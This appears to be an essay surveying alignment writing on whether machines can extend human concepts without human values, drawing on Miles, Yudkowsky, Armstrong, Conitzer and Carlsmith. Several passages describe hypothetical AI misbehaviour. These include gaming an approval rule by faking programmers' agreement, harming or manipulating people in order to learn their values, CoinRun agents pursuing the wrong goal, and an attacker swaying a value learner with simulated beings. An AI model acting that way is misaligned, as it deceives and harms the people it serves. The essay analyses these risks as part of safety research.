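The plan behind eliciting latent knowledge is to teach a machine people's concepts but not their values, so that people can question it about its plans and then decide for themselves. The training questions would all be like "Is the diamond on the pedestal?" and never like "Should we go ahead with this plan?" The AI safety educator Robert Miles, in *Learning Extensible Human Concepts Requires Human Values* (2022), argues that this can't work for situations far from the training data. A powerful machine's plans may lead to situations so strange that people's concepts no longer clearly apply. People would then revise their concepts, and Miles claims that how they do so depends on their values. A machine could therefore learn everyone's present concepts perfectly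 and still be unable to predict how they would classify the new situation.

Miles's note has no detailed example, but *Unnatural Categories* (Yudkowsky, 2008) has several. In one, a poison destroys a kidney, and another destroys most of the brain but leaves enough for the body to go on breathing in a hospital. People call only the second poison fatal. Yudkowsky attributes this to people caring much more about a brain than about a kidney. He calls a category "unnatural" if its boundary depends sensitively on the exact values of whoever draws it.

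The poisons are a weak example, because an observer that didn't care about anyone's death would still have good reason to make the same distinction. A woman without most of her brain will never walk to the door or take an umbrella again, which matters for predicting her behaviour. Yudkowsky's other example, Terri Schiavo, is better. She was a severely brain-damaged woman in Florida who died in 2005, after a long court battle, when doctors removed her feeding tube. People who agreed about what a DNA test or a maths question would show could still disagree about whether she was a person and whether letting her die was murder.

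In the companion essay *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky asks what a machine could learn about such a case from pictures of living and dead people in ancient Greece. Nobody there was on life support, so the person labelling the pictures never had to consider it, and her labels wouldn't show what she would have decided, however many pictures from the period she labelled.

*Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) takes an example from American law, which traditionally gave landowners everything above their land to an indefinite height. After aeroplanes were invented, this would have let landowners sue every airline that flew over their land. Congress made the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld this in 1946. A machine with a complete record of earlier choices about land would have had little basis for predicting the change. It would have been more likely to predict it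 if it had learned why people valued owning land and how much they would value flying.

Sotala thinks that values shape concepts from the beginning, not only in unusual cases. In his account, the brain groups situations together if they offer similar prospects of reward. He cites a DeepMind program that learned to play Space Invaders. It represented two game states as similar if their expected rewards were similar, even if they looked different on the screen. This is weak evidence about people, since the program was trained only to score points and had little else to organise its concepts by.

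Anyone who accepts Wentworth's natural abstractions can reply that values may determine which concepts people use, but the world determines which are available. An alien that cared about nothing on the surface of the Earth might have no concept of a tree, but that doesn't mean it could have had any of countless slightly different tree-like concepts instead. On this view, the judges of 1946 corrected a bad definition of owning land without changing the underlying concept. This view is plausible for trees, which form a distinct cluster, but less plausible where cases vary gradually, as they do between a healthy patient and one like Schiavo.

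It also fits poorly with concepts that contain an evaluation, which philosophers call "thick" concepts. A standard example is "cruel". Calling an act cruel describes it, roughly, as causing suffering, and also condemns it. If the description and the condemnation are separate, an observer could learn the description from neutral data and add the condemnation later. Some philosophers, such as John McDowell, doubt that the two can be separated so neatly. A surgeon who amputates a leg on a battlefield without anaesthetic causes terrible pain but isn't cruel, and an observer that didn't understand why people condemn cruelty might have trouble seeing why not. An observer could understand the condemnation without sharing it, though, just as an anthropologist can learn to use a community's word for blasphemy without believing in its god.

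Software engineers also use thick concepts, sometimes without noticing. Armstrong, Mindermann's co-author, gave the example of clickbait in *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, an interview with Filan. To call an article clickbait is to say that it attracts people's attention, which is a fact about their behaviour, and that this isn't good for them, which is a judgement about what they want. A programmer who tells a filter to treat list articles as likely clickbait has built that judgement into the filter.

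### Who counts as human

A value learner needs the concept of a human to determine whose values to learn. Its designers could use a biological criterion (a living member of the species), a psychological one (something with human beliefs and wants) or a social one (someone whom other people treat as one of them). These agree about nearly everyone alive today, but they come apart in some cases:

| Case | Biological | Psychological | Social |
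| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Embryo | yes | no | disputed |
| Patient who will never regain consciousness | yes | no longer | usually |
| Brain emulation (a working copy of a person's brain in software) | no | yes, if the copy is good | unsettled |
| Descendant with a heavily altered body and brain | doubtful | partly | probably, among their own families |

Each row could be decided either way, so there are 2⁴ = 16 versions of "human" that classify all the ordinary cases the same way. All sixteen would fit a training set of ordinary people equally well.

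The biological criterion counts embryos and unconscious patients as human, but including them adds little evidence about human values, because they don't do anything from which an observer could infer what they want. If the machine guessed what an embryo would want, it would be relying on its own assumptions. A patient may have said years earlier how she wished to be treated, but the machine would need to decide whether that wish still counts. The criterion also excludes emulations, even if they say clearly what they want.

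The psychological criterion includes emulations, which are easy to copy. If eight billion people and ten billion copies of one man all counted equally, the copies would have 56 per cent of the weight, and anyone who could afford the computers could outvote humanity. A reader of *Unnatural Categories* imagined a more hostile version. In it, a machine identifies its owner by his DNA, brain scans and records of his life. A rival simulates vast numbers of beings who fit this description but desperately want to sort pebbles correctly, so the machine starts sorting pebbles too.

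The result of the social criterion depends on whose treatment of others is used. A machine that had applied it in 1776, when the American Declaration of Independence called all men equal, would have learned little about what enslaved people wanted. Armstrong sees votes for women as a relatively direct and successful extension of the Declaration's moral idea. Most people now agree, but the extension helped form the values they use to judge it.

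A designer who takes a definition of "human" from a biology textbook may be taking a side in a moral dispute, because a phrase that looks like plain biology can carry a moral claim. According to George, in *Terri Schiavo*, some people believe that every human life has equal worth, whatever its stage of development or degree of infirmity. Others distinguish "mere biological human life" from the life of a person and think that only the second has this worth. An essay in the President's Council on Bioethics' *Human Dignity and Bioethics* notes that tradition considers human life infinitely valuable and even sacred.

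Deciding whose values to learn is different from deciding whom to protect, and this makes some of the cases easier. A machine could start with adults who can speak for themselves and learn from them how much embryos and unconscious patients matter. Its first list of humans could then be quite narrow without excluding everyone else from protection. But an emulation might still go unprotected if its wishes conflicted with those of the people on the list.

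Another option Armstrong mentions is to avoid creating beings that would blur the boundary, such as chimpanzees with increased intelligence. People could also choose not to create emulations, but embryos already exist.

### Humans who serve ants

Even if designers settled all these cases, a machine far more intelligent than people might think of options that people have no concepts for. Nobody can give an example of such an option, so Conitzer's *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* uses an analogy. It presents short memoirs by imaginary humans who do what ants would want "by the ants' own concepts".

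In one memoir the humans feel deep satisfaction whenever they kill an anteater. They cover much of the land with anteater farms and release the anteaters next to ant colonies so they can spear them. The ants would hate this if they understood it, but they cannot understand what a farm is.

In another memoir, the humans may use their knowledge but can take only actions that ants would recognise. When a deadly fungus spreads, they steer infected ants away from the colony but may not use an antifungal treatment, and many colonies collapse.

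Other humans may do anything except change the Ant Hill, which is sacred. They fill Mars with laboratories to protect the ants and plan to move the Earth as the sun evolves. The ants can never leave Earth, because that would violate the concept, though they might have liked to live on other planets in slightly different hills.

The last group of humans tries to work out what the ants would want if they knew what humans know. A Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences decides that some ants would like to travel at nearly the speed of light, so that they could watch other colonies develop faster. Conitzer doubts that such questions have answers, because an ant that could understand space travel would be a different creature. The council could instead maximise the ants' pleasure minus their pain, but then it would be following its own view of what is good for them.

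These stories cast doubt on whether it would be enough to learn people's present concepts and then keep to them. A rule strict enough to exclude the farms might also exclude the antifungal. But the analogy may exaggerate the difficulty, because people, unlike ants, have been able to learn about germs and could learn more with a machine's help. Conitzer accepts that the approaches he criticises may suit less extreme machines, but he isn't confident that people could learn to understand everything important. He notes that they still have little intuitive grasp of quantum physics after a century.

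### Learning both at once

If values affect how people extend their concepts, an observer might learn the two together, as the joint observer did with Alice's beliefs and tastes. Suppose the observer is predicting whether a woman would accept a brain emulation as human, though she has never thought about it. It starts by giving equal probability to two reasons people might matter to her, their experiences and their membership of the species. To use invented numbers, it gives a 90 per cent chance that someone who cares about experiences would accept the emulation, and a 10 per cent chance that someone who cares about the species would. It therefore gives a 50 per cent chance that she would accept it. A million photographs of ordinary people, each labelled "human", won't change this figure, because the labels would be the same whether or not her concept includes emulations.

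Then she signs a document asking doctors to let her die if she will never regain consciousness. Suppose that 80 per cent of people who care about experiences would sign it, and 20 per cent of those who care about the species. The observer now puts 80 per cent on experiences, and the chance that she would accept the emulation is

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

This supports Miles's claim that neutral data can't answer the question, but it also shows that the circularity need not prevent learning. The observer used evidence about what she values to infer something about how she would extend a concept. This required a list of possible concepts and values and a theory of how they go together. Records of old arguments about land, votes or medical treatment could provide some of this. But a machine can't learn this way without values entering its training, and keeping them out was part of the appeal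 of eliciting latent knowledge.

Another problem is that a machine that acts while it is still learning needs some grasp of people's values to collect evidence about them safely. If its only goal were accuracy, it might hurt people to see how they react, or manipulate their values to make them simpler to learn. An instruction not to do anything cruel wouldn't help if it hadn't yet learned what counts as cruel. The obvious precaution is to train it first on books and other records, without letting it affect anyone. Developers already train language models on text first, so the problem is probably less serious for a machine built on a language model than for a machine that starts with nothing. The precaution still fails if the machine's initial understanding of people is badly wrong in a situation the records don't cover.

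### Concept extrapolation

Armstrong has worked on extending concepts directly. He uses the term "model splintering" for cases where "features no longer make sense because the world-model has changed" (*Concept extrapolation key posts*). Concept extrapolation means safely extending the old concept or goal to the new situation. Sometimes there is only one good way to do this. For example, physicists' concept of energy changed slightly with relativity, but the new concept clearly continues the old one. The everyday idea of temperature, however, has at least two successors, a quantity in physics and the feeling of being hot or cold.

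Armstrong's simplest example is a machine that learns from pictures of faces. Every smiling face has "happy" written on it and every other face has "sad", so the machine can do equally well by using the words or the expressions. Later it sees unlabelled pictures in which the word and the expression don't match. It should then detect the mismatch and generate a separate candidate goal from each feature.

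A second example shows how the machine finds the features. The labelled pictures always show a zero above another zero, or a one above another one. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but each curve of each digit could also be used to sort the pictures. The useful division is between top and bottom if the unlabelled pictures include a zero above a one, but different features matter if they combine the left half of one digit with the right half of another. The unlabelled pictures therefore help determine which extensions are worth considering, without anyone stating a value. Similarly, an observer that met its first brain emulation could notice that human wants no longer always come with human bodies.

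In the interview, Armstrong said his group had published a benchmark based on the faces and could separate the features with fairly standard gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks. He hoped to extend the work to agents that act. One possible test was CoinRun, a simple video game in which the coin is always at the far right during training. Agents trained on it learn to run to the right, and they ignore the coin if someone moves it. Separating a word from a smile is good evidence that a machine can find simple alternatives, but working out what people mean by a good life is much harder. Armstrong called the images a toy version of the problem and had no proof that the approach would work in general.

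He thinks most of the difficulty is in getting the right candidate onto the list. A machine that is unsure whether its goal is to make people happy or to make videos of happy people has done well, because its designers could tell it which one they meant. It could also compromise. Suppose, for illustration, that it has ten units of effort, puts a into making people happy and b into making videos, and tries to maximise log a + log b. An even split scores 3.22, while putting nine units into videos and one into people scores only 2.20. With the even split, half the effort would still go on videos that nobody wanted, but the other half would go on making people happy.

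Filan objected that some candidate goals can't be combined. Suppose he wants his bank balance to be high. Everything he has done so far also fits the goal of having a high balance until the Bitcoin blockchain, a public record that keeps getting longer, reaches a certain length, and a low balance after that. Once the blockchain reaches that length, the two goals are exact opposites, so no compromise between them is possible.

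Armstrong replied that human values don't usually reverse for no reason. An observer could learn this from other values or from what people say about how their preferences ought to change, or designers could build it in. This assumption is reasonable, and similar to scientists' assumption that the laws of nature will stay the same, but someone has to decide what counts as a reason. Armstrong acknowledged that human judgement distinguishes irrelevant changes, like a longer blockchain, from important ones, like everyone losing consciousness. He also said that judging whether a concept has extended well depends on people's values.

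Armstrong, then, seems to accept much of Miles's premise while being more hopeful about what follows. In an online discussion, he described the goal as having an AI construct "reasonable extensions of human values" rather than find the true ones. This makes the task easier because several answers might be acceptable, but the machine still needs to know what people would consider reasonable.

### Asking

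If a machine finds two ways to extend a concept, it could ask a person which one she means. Yudkowsky objects that the machine would first need the right concepts of "ask", "me" and "say 'Yes'". The computer scientist Bill Hibbard had suggested that expressions of human agreement could correct a machine's idea of happiness. Yudkowsky replied that a powerful machine might satisfy this rule by producing huge numbers of things it classed as programmers saying yes.

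Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, thinks this objection sets too high a standard. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, he argues that a concept only has to be reliable enough for the way the machine uses it. A machine that applies a concept in the course of its work, without trying to find as many examples as it can, has much less reason to look for strange things that fit it. Carlsmith adds that cases often matter less as they become more doubtful. Someone who values life needn't care much about a self-replicating pattern in a computer program, even though there may be no answer to whether it is alive. This argument is convincing for computer patterns but much less so for disputed cases of "human", since, as Armstrong notes, embryos are the subject of some of the fiercest disagreements.

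Del Rivo (2024), in *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts*, points out that we can learn other people's concepts by asking them only if they are honest, have a language and divide up the world roughly as we do. A machine with a very different ontology might not be able to phrase its question in terms a person understands. Armstrong calls asking a practical stopgap for current systems.

Carlsmith gives manipulation as an example of a concept that machines must extend well. A very capable machine may find ways of influencing people that they don't understand, and it would have to judge whether they would object if they did understand. It can't rely on asking them, because someone who has been manipulated successfully may sincerely deny it. Carlsmith expects advanced machines to be able to work out how people would extend their concepts. He is more worried about whether the machines will be disposed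 to act on that knowledge.

Carlsmith also thinks that there may be no objectively correct way to extend many moral concepts, such as those people use to decide whether experiments on pigs are acceptable. People may still want a machine to extend them as humans would. The match needn't be perfect, since two people with slightly different ideas of honesty can both be honest whenever it matters, and a machine with a third idea might be too. He suggests first building machines for work that doesn't depend on such fine judgements, and then using their help with the harder concepts. Those first machines might already be able to manipulate people, though, so they may need the concept of manipulation from the start.

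### Imitation and approval

Some approaches, such as imitation, avoid describing anyone's values. An imitator does what a person would do in its place, so it doesn't need to know the person's goals. It still has to know whom to copy and which of that person's movements are actions. A robot with wheels also needs some idea of what counts as doing the same thing as someone with legs. This is much easier in text, because the action is the next word, though developers who want a model to imitate people must still decide which text people wrote.

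Imitation is harder in a new situation, because the imitator must judge which earlier situations it resembles. In one of Conitzer's memoirs, humans who have studied infection identify the fungus quickly, but they keep doing much the same things for the ants as before, such as building bridges and killing predators. Conitzer suggests that training by demonstration could cause this failure. He also considers machines that imitate people very well with only a shallow understanding, and thinks they might still be dangerous because of their speed and numbers.

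Paul Christiano has proposed machines that do whatever a designated person would approve of most if she thought about it carefully. Such a machine would choose each action by predicting her opinion of it, rather than trying to maximize her future approval, so it should have less reason to pressure her or produce fake signs of her approval. She would apply her own concepts, such as cruelty and honesty, so the machine wouldn't need separate definitions of them.

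But the machine would need to know who the designated person is, what counts as her approval and what "thinking carefully" means. If it can't predict how her concepts would change after long reflection, Miles's objection applies too. It would also need to describe its actions in terms she can understand, or she might approve of silencing the reporters who could have told her about a genocide.

Learning from one person instead of everyone has the advantage of not requiring a general definition of "human". But it also gives that person's concepts an authority that nobody else's would have. If she didn't consider brain emulations human, the machine wouldn't treat them as human either, whatever they told it.
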